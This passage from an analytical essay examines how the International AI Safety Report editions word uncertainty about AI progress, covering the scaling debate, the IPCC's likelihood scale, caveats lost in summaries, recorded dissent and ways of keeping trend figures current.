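| 2025 report | Slow, rapid or extremely rapid | Expert opinion and evidence support all three |
| 2026 report | From a plateau to rapid acceleration | "Little expert consensus" on which is most likely |

The interim report describes some experts as thinking a slowdown "by far most likely" and others as thinking extremely rapid progress "possible or likely", but these groups overlap. Someone who gives a slowdown an 85% chance and extremely rapid progress a 5% chance belongs to both. Only those who think extremely rapid progress is likely contradict the first group, and Bengio does not indicate how many of them there are.

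The 2025 wording cites evidence as well as expert opinion. Bengio wrote that "both expert opinions and available evidence support each of these trajectories". That could mean the evidence is evenly balanced, or only that each trajectory has some evidence in its favour. His Chair's note on o3 leans towards rapid progress, describing the results as evidence that the pace "may remain high or even accelerate". The neutral sentence about trajectories comes 35 pages after the note and refers to it only in a footnote.

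The 2026 report no longer mentions the group that thought a slowdown was by far the most likely outcome. Bengio and colleagues report little consensus on the trajectory, but write in the introduction that "most experts expect that AI will continue to improve". The two statements are compatible, because experts can agree that AI will improve and disagree about how fast. But the key information for the section on 2030, where an official would probably look first, mentions only the disagreement.

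The 2024 and 2025 editions also never define "slow" or "rapid", so two experts could expect the same progress and describe it differently. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year, so progress could slow considerably and still be fast compared with most technologies. The 2026 edition is clearer because the OECD's scenarios describe what AI systems could do in each case, though they don't include probabilities.

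### What the common phrases leave out

Readers who see "some experts think" learn that a view has defenders, but not how many, what they study or why they hold it. The International AI Safety Report 2025 divides expert opinion on society losing control of AI in the next several years into three groups. Some experts consider it implausible, some consider it likely, and some give it a modest likelihood but think it deserves attention because the harm could be severe. This description would be equally true if nine in ten experts belonged to one group. The report's references show who has published on a question, but not how many researchers agree.

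Both the interim report and the 2026 report use "most experts agree" to introduce lists of what AI can and cannot do, but neither cites a survey for them. The lists may well be right, but readers have to trust the writers' impression of their field. Bengio and colleagues do better on whether AI could greatly accelerate AI research. They follow "experts disagree" with median probabilities from a pilot survey, so readers can at least see how much the experts disagree.

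Statements that begin "if recent trends continue" show what a growth rate implies, but not how likely the trend is to continue. They are also hard to prove wrong, because if the trend stops, the condition is not met. In 2025 Bengio gave some guidance on this likelihood, judging that the current pace of compute growth would probably not last beyond the 2020s. The 2026 edition leaves open whether companies will keep paying for growth at that pace even until then.

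Ranges look more exact than "some experts", but their meaning is often unclear. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs in 2030 will need 4 to 16 GW of power, which barely overlaps with the previous edition's range of 1 to 5 GW. Neither edition explains whether the earlier range was a rough guess or was meant to contain the true value nine times out of ten, and the revision is startling only in the second case. The 2026 edition also argues that efforts to expand US power supply are probably enough for runs of around 10 GW, and concludes that energy will likely not stop compute growth this decade. That conclusion doesn't cover the upper part of its range, which extends to 16 GW.

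The 2026 executive summary gives shortages of data or energy as examples of why progress might slow, but it doesn't rank the possible bottlenecks. In the technical supplement, Bengio and colleagues expect neither energy nor chips to prevent further growth in compute before 2030. They say uncertainty about future investment is a major reason why future capabilities are hard to predict. An official who read only the summary would therefore worry about energy and miss investment, which they treat as the more serious constraint.

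The full editions also have passages on evidence gaps, which Bengio introduced in 2025 to make the report more useful to policymakers. In 2026 the gaps about future capabilities include when particular abilities will appear, whether energy and chip supply can keep up, and how far AI can automate its own development. These passages are useful for deciding what research to fund but less useful for judging a forecast, because they don't estimate how much filling a gap would change the forecast. The question about automation probably matters most, since Bengio and colleagues write that a strong feedback loop could compress decades of progress into years, but it gets about as much space as the others.

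### The dispute over scaling

Much of this wording reflects a disagreement about scaling, which means training models with ever more compute and data. In the interim report, Bengio asks whether scaling and refining existing techniques will be enough for rapid progress, or whether it will require new research breakthroughs. He attributes the disagreement to differences in how researchers interpret past progress.

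The case for scaling starts from the scaling laws, which describe how models get predictably better at predicting text as their resources grow. Better prediction should bring wider abilities because the training text contains many kinds of task. For example, a model that has become better at predicting the last line of a worked calculation has probably become better at calculating. Supporters also believe that past gains involved real advances in understanding and reasoning. If both claims are right, much more compute, perhaps with "moderate conceptual innovations", could produce AI that performs at a broadly human level on most cognitive tasks.

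Sceptics accept that test scores have risen but doubt that the scores mean as much as they seem to. They argue that deep learning, the method behind current systems, does not provide causal reasoning, common sense, a flexible model of the world or the ability to abstract from a few examples. Bengio notes, for example, that a model trained on the sentence "Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany" may be unable to say who the ninth Chancellor was. Bengio also notes that developers had accidentally trained some models on the solutions to benchmark problems, so those models could score well without the ability being tested. If the missing abilities need a conceptual breakthrough, progress could take many years, because breakthroughs are rare and developers may struggle to apply a new method at scale.

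The scaling laws cannot resolve the disagreement, because they are patterns in past results, with no mathematical guarantee that they will hold for larger models, and they predict average performance much better than they predict particular abilities. Bengio also suggested that the two positions might be compatible. Current systems reasoned less well than most people, but each generation improved on the last, and researchers were already trying to adapt existing models to slower, more analytical reasoning.

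### Evidence since the interim report

Later results supported that suggestion. In September 2024, four months after the interim report, OpenAI released o1, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. The best models had scored around 5% in 2021 on MATH, a benchmark of mathematical word problems. Bengio reports that o1 scored 94.8%, about the same as a gold medallist in the International Mathematical Olympiad.

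Then in December, OpenAI's o3 model did far better than its predecessors on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. This was more awkward for the sceptics, who had said that deep learning lacked abilities such as abstraction from limited data. Bengio admitted that many experts, including himself, had until recently thought the result out of reach.

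Other findings in the 2025 report support the sceptics. Adding obviously irrelevant sentences to simple mathematical word problems reduced the accuracy of a preview version of o1 by 17.5%. Two studies found that errors rise faster with the number of reasoning steps than a constant error rate per step would predict. A model that got each step right 99% of the time would solve about 60% of 50-step problems, and it would do worse if its steps became less reliable as the problem went on. This matters for the claim that models reason, because someone who has understood a method can usually keep applying it.

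Comparing the lists of abilities in the interim report with those in the 2026 report gives a rough idea of what changed in between.

| | 2024 interim report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and science that AI can do | Textbook problems | Well-posed, exam-style problems at graduate level |
| Programming that AI can do | Short programs | Writing and debugging code for narrow, well-defined tasks |
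| Not yet possible: robotics | Useful household tasks | Useful household tasks |
| Not yet possible: accuracy | Reliably avoiding false statements | Avoiding false statements with very high reliability |
| Not yet possible: originality | Entirely novel complex ideas | Problems that need novel insight |

AI became much better at what it could already do, but its weaknesses stayed almost the same. Later results on FrontierMath and in METR's tests of judgement fit this pattern.

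Neither side has clearly won, partly because nobody defined "breakthrough" in advance. Supporters of scaling can describe reasoning models as a refinement, since developers made them by further training models of the existing kind. Sceptics can reply that making models larger was not enough and that a new idea was needed. The evidence against the sceptics' timing is stronger. The interim report warned that a necessary breakthrough could take many years, but large gains in mathematics and programming came within months, whether or not the method behind them counts as a breakthrough. The sceptics' case is much stronger for common sense and physical tasks.

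Scaling also looks more expensive than it did. Bengio cites research in which performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the compute used to answer a question. If ten times the compute brings one improvement, a second of the same size requires a hundred times the original amount. He also notes that, despite news reports, nobody had scientifically established that the main scaling laws had broken down. Supporters could therefore be right that the trend will continue but wrong that companies will be willing to pay for it.

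The 2026 report's section on future capabilities no longer presents the two sides in this way. Bengio and colleagues ask whether reasoning skills will extend beyond mathematics and programming, whether resources will run short and whether AI will speed up AI research. These questions are easier to test than whether a model has common sense. But readers who start with the 2026 report will not learn why some researchers doubted the whole approach, or whether later evidence has supported those doubts.

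### The climate panel's scale

The IPCC, the climate science panel, asks its authors to use fixed terms for uncertainty. They rate their confidence in a finding on a five-step scale from very low to very high, based on whether the evidence is limited, medium or robust and how consistent it is. If they can quantify the uncertainty, they may also use likelihood terms with defined probabilities.

| Term | Probability |
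|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99% to 100% |
| Very likely | 90% to 100% |
| Likely | 66% to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33% to 66% |
| Unlikely | 0% to 33% |
| Very unlikely | 0% to 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0% to 1% |

The AI report uses many of the same words without these definitions. When Bengio calls continued growth in training resources "likely feasible", one reader may take that to mean a 60% chance and another 95%. This ambiguity is particularly serious because officials in some 30 countries read the report, many of them in a second language. A common scale would reduce the ambiguity and let readers compare editions. Readers would notice if the chance of a slowdown went from "likely" in one year to "unlikely" in the next, but the change from "by far most likely" to "little expert consensus" is easy to miss.

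The IPCC's climate scale also has the advantage of separating the strength of the evidence from the probability of an event. "Experts disagree" can mean that good studies conflict or that hardly any studies exist. In the IPCC's terms, claims about the growth of training compute might have medium evidence and high agreement, while claims about the pace of AI progress after 2030 might have limited evidence and low agreement.

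There are good arguments against copying the IPCC's scale. Climate scientists can derive many of their probabilities from physical models and long records of observations. AI researchers have a few short data series and no accepted theory of how abilities develop, so a term such as "very likely" could make a guess look like a measurement. The writers would also have to agree on each term, and the interim report's team had only about six months to write the whole document. Readers might still misunderstand the terms. In experiments published in 2009, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that people misread the IPCC's likelihood terms even when they had the definitions, though printing the numbers beside the words helped.

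The IPCC estimates how much warming would follow under each of its emissions scenarios, but it does not usually assign likelihoods to the scenarios themselves, because emissions depend on what people decide to do. AI investment depends on decisions too, so the AI report's conditional statements are a reasonable starting point. But they lack the second half of the IPCC's method, a likelihood for the outcome if the condition holds. One example is the probability that AI systems could complete a week-long software project with an 80% success rate by 2030 if training compute kept growing fourfold a year.

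The confidence terms would be easier to adopt than the likelihood terms, because they need no percentages. Bengio promised something similar in 2024, when he wrote that the next edition should sometimes be more explicit about how compelling particular pieces of research were. He kept the promise only in places. For instance, the 2025 report marks its estimate of algorithmic efficiency with "higher uncertainty" but gives no grade to the other four growth rates in the same list. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues explain in the introduction that some risks have robust empirical evidence while others rest on models, laboratory studies or theory. A grade beside each key finding would make that information easier for busy readers to use.

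### How caveats disappear in summaries

Most officials will read a summary, so its wording matters more than the body's. The press release issued the same day as the 2026 report shows how much a summary can omit from the report's statements about software tasks.

| Passage | Task length | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Section on current capabilities | Just over two hours, or 25 minutes | 50%, or 80% |
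| Section on 2030, main text | Days by the end of the decade | 80% |
| Section on 2030, key information | "Multiple days" by 2030 | None |
| Key developments, at the front | About half an hour | "Reliably" |
| Press release | "Multiple hours" in 2025 | None |

The key information leaves out the 80% success rate and the main text's warning that this rate is probably too low for much unsupervised work. A minister could therefore reasonably conclude that by 2030 a company will be able to hand several days of programming to AI and expect the work to be completed.

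"Reliably" is the worst choice of word, because an agent with an 80% success rate fails one task in five. If it had to do five such tasks in a row, and the results were independent, it would complete all five only about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). Bengio and colleagues use the word more carefully in their section on current capabilities, where they say that reliably automating long or complex tasks is infeasible for now.

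The press release from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report (2026) goes further, announcing that AI could autonomously complete "some" software tasks that would take a person multiple hours. The claim is defensible, because the best systems completed half of their attempts at tasks of about two hours. But the key developments give a task length of half an hour, and neither they nor the press release explain the difference. The release's highlights also don't mention the uncertainty about progress to 2030.

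BetaKit's *Bengio-led AI safety report warns of growing risks amid rapid capability gains* went beyond the press release. It reported that progress could slow or plateau, continue at its current pace or accelerate dramatically, and quoted the executive summary's warning that the pace was "hard to predict". But it used firmer wording in one place. Bengio and colleagues had written that current trends were "consistent with continued improvement", which does not rule out other outcomes, whereas the article said the researchers "anticipate" continued improvement. The article also repeated the summary's examples of possible causes of a slowdown, data and energy, but left out the supplement's more reassuring view of energy.

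A summary can be clearer than the main text. The interim report's main text compares the models it forecasts for the end of 2026 with those "currently published", while its executive summary gives 2023 as the year of comparison. The key information could also have been more precise with the addition of five words, "in about 80% of attempts".

### Recorded dissent

The interim report has a section called "Differing views". Bengio and the secretariat tried to reach consensus among the 32 members of the Expert Advisory Panel, then sent the panel a near-final draft. Members who still disagreed could ask to have their views printed.

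The section contains only two notes, both from Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland. In one, he objected that the tone was "excessively negative". He accepted that the text described the future of AI as open, but thought the language could suggest that the outlook was bleak whatever people did, which might weaken the report's influence on policymakers. In the other, he asked for broader coverage of AI's effects on society and called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission. Neither note concerns compute, scaling or the pace of progress.

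Only panel members could record a dissent. The scaling dispute is mainly among researchers, many of whom were writers or Senior Advisers and could not record one, so the lack of a recorded dissent on the trend data does not show that everyone accepted the data. According to the disclaimer at the front, the text does not represent the views of any particular individual in the writing or advisory groups, so being listed as a contributor does not imply endorsing a particular forecast.

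The tables of contents of the 2025 and 2026 reports list no section for differing views. Perhaps no panel member asked for a note, or the Chair dropped the practice. Both editions acknowledge disagreement only in general terms. In 2025, as in 2024, the experts wrote that they continued to disagree on questions "minor and major", and Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2026 that contributors "differ on some points". A government could ask its own nominee whether they doubted the projections for 2030, but other readers have no way to find out.

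A better procedure would let writers and Senior Advisers record dissents too, and ask them to name the claim they reject. A note that one adviser thought the stated growth rate for compute was too high, with a sentence explaining why, would help readers more than another "some experts disagree". However, contributors might spend their time negotiating notes instead of improving the text, and a few outspoken members could appear to represent a larger group than they do.

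### Too alarming, too cautious or too balanced

Seoighe's complaint about tone is the only one of these criticisms that the report records. The interim report had already partly answered it by stating that "nothing about the future of AI is inevitable". In 2025 Bengio wrote that uncertainty "can evoke fatalism", which is close to Seoighe's worry, but insisted that people's choices would determine the future. He also explained that the report concentrates on risks because that is its purpose, and that policymakers need to weigh AI's benefits as well. This is a fair reply about scope but a weaker one about tone, because page after page of risks may leave a reader gloomy even if the introduction mentions benefits.

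The record on AI capabilities suggests the opposite problem, too much caution. Experts underestimated progress on abstract reasoning and FrontierMath, and the 2026 projection of software skills used the slower of two available trends. Bengio addressed the first of these in his Chair's note, where he asked readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the writers finished their risk assessments. But a report can underestimate how quickly AI will improve and still devote too much space to what could go wrong.

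The hardest criticism to answer is that the report is too balanced to be useful. If progress could be anything from slow to extremely rapid, supporters of almost any policy can cite the report. Bengio defended this approach in 2024, arguing that research had not yet produced a consensus and that in many cases it was more honest to describe the state of opinion than to put forward confident views. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues warned governments against both underestimating new capabilities and overreacting to advances that may have little practical use. They called contingency planning across several scenarios "essential".

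Planning for several futures is sensible, but governments still have to decide how much to spend on each. Suppose a precaution costs £1 billion and would prevent £20 billion of damage if progress accelerated dramatically. On average, it is worth paying for if the chance of that acceleration is above 5%. A finance ministry can't decide whether to pay if it knows only that the acceleration is "plausible", which could mean 2% or 40%. Even a rough range of probabilities, with the number of experts who gave estimates and how much those estimates differed, would be more useful than carefully balanced wording.

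## Keeping findings current between editions

Even a carefully worded finding becomes inaccurate once the figures behind it are out of date. The length of the software tasks that AI models can complete has recently doubled about every four months, but full editions of the International AI Safety Report appear only about once a year.

### How old the evidence is

Bengio says writing ended on 5 December 2024 for the 2025 report. The report came out 46 to 57 days later, between 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek released the R1 model that he mentions in his opening note, and 31 January. For the other editions, the age of the trend data gives a rough idea of the lag.

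| Edition | Published | Recent trend evidence in it | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 interim report | May 2024 | Largest publicly reported training run, from 2023 | At least 4 months |
| 2025 report | Late January 2025 | Writing ended on 5 December 2024 | 7 to 8 weeks |
| First Key Update | 15 October 2025 | Test scores as of August 2025 | 6 to 11 weeks |
| Second Key Update | 25 November 2025 | Attack tests on models released up to July 2025 | 4 to 5 months |
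| 2026 report | 3 February 2026 | Time horizon of GPT-5, from August 2025 | 6 months |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because an edition can be more up to date on one subject than on another. The 2026 report's OECD scenarios, for example, use information up to October 2025. The full editions also have to be ready for international summits, even when forecasting groups are about to publish new results. METR, for instance, released its revised time horizons five days before the 2026 report came out.

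Each edition's evidence ages mostly after publication. When the 2026 report replaced the 2025 report, the older edition's evidence was 14 months old. Over 14 months, time horizons grow fourfold if they double every seven months and elevenfold if they double every four months.

### The note on o3

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, 15 days after the writers had finished the 2025 report. Bengio responded with a two-page Chair's note at the front of the report. He wrote that o3 had beaten all earlier models on certain tests, and that on some of these it had also beaten many, but not all, human experts.

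His explanation was that OpenAI had let the model use more computing power on each problem, which is known as inference scaling and might overcome some earlier limitations. Inference scaling generally makes a model more expensive to use, but he pointed to R1 as evidence that researchers were bringing the cost down. He added that the results made it more important to understand how developers' own use of AI affects the speed of AI development. The 2026 report addressed that question with METR's pilot survey.

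The note added a caveat to the finished text but did not change its assessments. Bengio listed areas where o3 could matter, including cyber attacks, biological attacks, the labour market, loss of control and energy use, and asked readers to remember that AI had improved since the writers assessed these risks. But he said there was no information to confirm or rule out major new risks. Officials therefore knew the assessments were out of date, but not which ones to change or by how much.

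The chart in the note makes progress look slightly faster than it was. It plots every other model at its release date but o3 at its announcement date, which was earlier than its release. The caption discloses this, and also that some recent models benefited from better supporting software and more computation during the tests.

Bengio's main conclusion, that progress might stay fast or speed up, has held up well. The individual scores seem less reliable, since Epoch AI found a much lower FrontierMath score for the released version of o3. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an October 2025 opinion article for Transformer, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl put the best FrontierMath score at about 10% at the start of the year and about 25% by then. A reader comparing the article with the January note would have seen 25% in both and might have concluded that nothing had improved.

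### Why the Key Updates exist

In the foreword to the first Key Update, Bengio wrote that AI was "moving too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace" and that important changes could happen within months, sometimes weeks.

The second reason Bengio and colleagues gave in their article was that people get used to new abilities so quickly that they find it hard to judge how fast AI is improving. In January 2025, reasoning models were a recent development with uncertain implications. By October, millions of people used them every day without finding them remarkable. A regular update can help by putting the old and new figures side by side.

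They also wrote that the update kept the report's high standards, expert input and international backing. The Expert Advisory Panel had the same role as in a full edition. But the published lists of contributors suggest that fewer outsiders checked the text.

| | First Key Update | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Senior Advisers | 23 | 24 |
| Industry and civil society reviewers | None listed | About 50 organisations |
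| Other people thanked for comments | 5 | About 70 |

The update is far shorter than the full report, so it needed fewer reviewers. Its list of reviewers may also be incomplete. *First key update* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, names four Australian civil society and industry contributors, including the Gradient Institute and Harmony Intelligence, but none of the four appears in the update itself. All four are listed as reviewers of the 2026 report, so the department may have mixed up the two documents.

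Two of the five people thanked, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Marius Hobbhahn, had co-written Epoch AI papers. They were well qualified to spot a misread chart, but Epoch AI was one of the update's main sources of trend data.

### From larger models to longer reasoning

The first Key Update changed the explanation of why AI was improving. Bengio wrote that developers had previously made progress largely by building bigger models with more data and computing power. In 2025, many of the biggest gains came instead from reinforcement learning and inference scaling.

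In the Transformer article, Bengio and colleagues took this shift as a sign that developers still had other clever techniques to discover and that AI was "more likely to continue improving than to plateau". Four months later, the 2026 report presented a plateau as one of several plausible futures, without describing it as less likely than continued improvement.

Training runs were still growing, however. Bengio noted that the four largest runs so far had all produced models published in 2025. The update's key information contrasts reasoning training with larger models more sharply than this evidence justifies. Bengio and colleagues made the 2026 report more balanced by adding that more computing power for initial training also continues to improve models.

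The update used data from two forecasting groups. Epoch AI supplied the sizes of training runs and a chart of scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The best score had risen from 41% to over 60% in less than a year. METR supplied the time horizons, a comparison of them across fields, and an experiment in which 16 experienced developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they used AI tools. The experiment was useful for balancing the rising test scores, although Bengio also cited larger workplace experiments in which developers with AI tools completed 26% more tasks.

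The update contains no expert surveys or scenarios like those in the 2026 report. Its one forecast with both a date and a probability comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which was 95% to 100% confident that AI would make cyber attacks more effective by 2027.

The Transformer article described the growth of time horizons from a different starting point, giving a rise from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August. This implies the same doubling time as the update's figures.

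The second Key Update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), needed such data less because it was about safeguards. Only one of its six highlights is about the pace of capabilities. According to that highlight, open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were less than a year behind the best closed models, and the gap had shrunk. This makes outdated capability estimates a bigger problem, because an ability that only a few companies control when an edition comes out could be freely available before the next one. The evidence for the update's main trend in safeguards, a fall in the success rate of attacks on AI models, comes from results that AI companies reported.

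In the PR Newswire press release *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), Bengio said the aim was to "continually provide" decision-makers with timely updates. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources still counted two Key Updates when it revised its page on 1 June 2026. Bengio and the British and Indian ministers gave no date for another update or a third edition in their forewords to the 2026 report. If a new update took as long as the first, it would come out around the end of October 2026.

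### The UN panel's report

On 1 July, five months after the 2026 AI Safety Report, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) gave newer values for many of the same trends. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. At least four of its other members have worked on the AI Safety Report: Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir as Senior Advisers, Hoda Heidari as a writer and Balaraman Ravindran as India's nominee.

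The panel favours the same sources as the International AI Safety Report. It takes benchmark scores and company revenue from Epoch AI and time horizons from METR, and it also cites the 2026 report. When the panel and the report agree on a trend, their findings are mostly based on the same data.

| Best score | October 2025 | UN panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in over 100 subjects) | About 25% | 45% |
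| GPQA Diamond | 85% | About 95% |
| FrontierMath | About 25% | 88% |

The October figures are from the Transformer article. The United Nations gives 19% for FrontierMath in January 2025, which matches neither the Chair's note nor the article. The most likely reasons are that different organisations ran the tests and that Epoch AI revised the problems.

The panel treats time horizons better than the 2026 report does. It reports a doubling time of 6.6 months over the longer period and 4.6 months since October 2024, and its executive summary gives a range of four to seven months. It also covers the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 benchmarks into one scale. The top score on the index rose by 8.1 points a year before April 2024 and 15.3 points a year afterwards.

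The panel's economic evidence is also easier to interpret. The 2026 report showed AI companies' revenue but not their spending. The United Nations gives both, with about $73 billion of annualised revenue and about $650 billion of annualised capital spending. The comparison is still imperfect because the revenue belongs mostly to model developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, while the spending is by Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle, which have other businesses to support.

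Even so, part of the report was already out of date. The panel adapted its chart of the two accelerating trends from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data up to December 2025. The highest label on the time horizon axis is four hours, although METR had measured a time horizon of 12 hours for a model released in February. The benchmark chart is newer, but its two titles give different end dates, April and May 2026.

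The panel plans to issue thematic briefs during the year. The subjects it lists include the environment, child safety and financial markets, but not the pace of AI progress, so the briefs may not update readers on capabilities as a Key Update does. The next annual report will inform a meeting in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for the United Nations' *Preliminary Report*.

The UN panel may find it easier to keep political support. Two of its 40 members are from the United States, whose government declined to back the 2026 report. But members serve in a personal capacity and don't have to endorse every point, so their agreement does not commit any government to the numbers.

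### Four ways to keep the figures current

More frequent updates are the most direct way to keep findings current, but they take up reviewers' and writers' time. Everyone in the first Key Update's writing group also worked on the 2026 report, which came out less than four months later. The 2026 report contained two conflicting projections for training compute even after a full review, and a quarterly document with a handful of outside readers would probably contain more such errors. Governments do not have to approve the text, so extra updates would not require more negotiations, but a government's backing means less if its nominee had no time to read the draft.

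The updates could be better timed without increasing their number. The first update arrived almost nine months after the 2025 report, and the second followed only six weeks later. A capabilities update in July would have come halfway between the two full editions.

**Live links to the groups' datasets** would give readers the latest values and corrections. For example, they would have shown readers that Epoch AI rated SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its page for that benchmark in September 2026. But nobody on the Expert Advisory Panel would have reviewed the new values, and some would no longer match the text. METR's estimate for GPT-5, for instance, rose by more than half when METR changed its tasks. Governments might also hesitate to back a document whose figures a private organisation can change at any time. A saved copy of the data next to each link would solve most of these problems.

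The International AI Safety Report already cites pages that change, without showing which version it used. For example, the first Key Update cites an Epoch AI database dated 2024 as its source for the four largest training runs of 2025.

Dating each figure is the easiest remedy, because it needs almost no extra review and gives governments nothing to disagree about. The first Key Update gives a month for the score on Humanity's Last Exam but not for the time horizon. If it had stated that GPT-5 had a horizon of 137 minutes in August 2025, readers could have updated the figure themselves. Assuming the horizon doubled every four to seven months, they would have expected about 4 to 6.5 hours by February 2026. METR's December estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, 4 hours 49 minutes, is within that range. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, 12 hours, is well above the range, though METR had changed its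 tasks by then.

Findings stated as wider ranges stay current for longer. A doubling time of four to seven months implies 3.3-fold to 8-fold growth over one year, which is precise enough to plan with, but about 120-fold to 4,100-fold growth over four years. Governments can easily agree on a range that wide because each can point to the end that suits its policy. A wide range can also be hard to check, as the interim report's compute forecast for the end of 2026 showed.

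It would be best to include dated figures and one-year ranges in every edition and publish a short table of new values every three months. The Expert Advisory Panel could review the choice of data and the calculations once a year, so the secretariat would only need to check the numbers each quarter. This would work as long as the forecasting groups kept measuring the same thing. When METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, a new number alone would have misled readers, so someone would have had to write and review an explanation.
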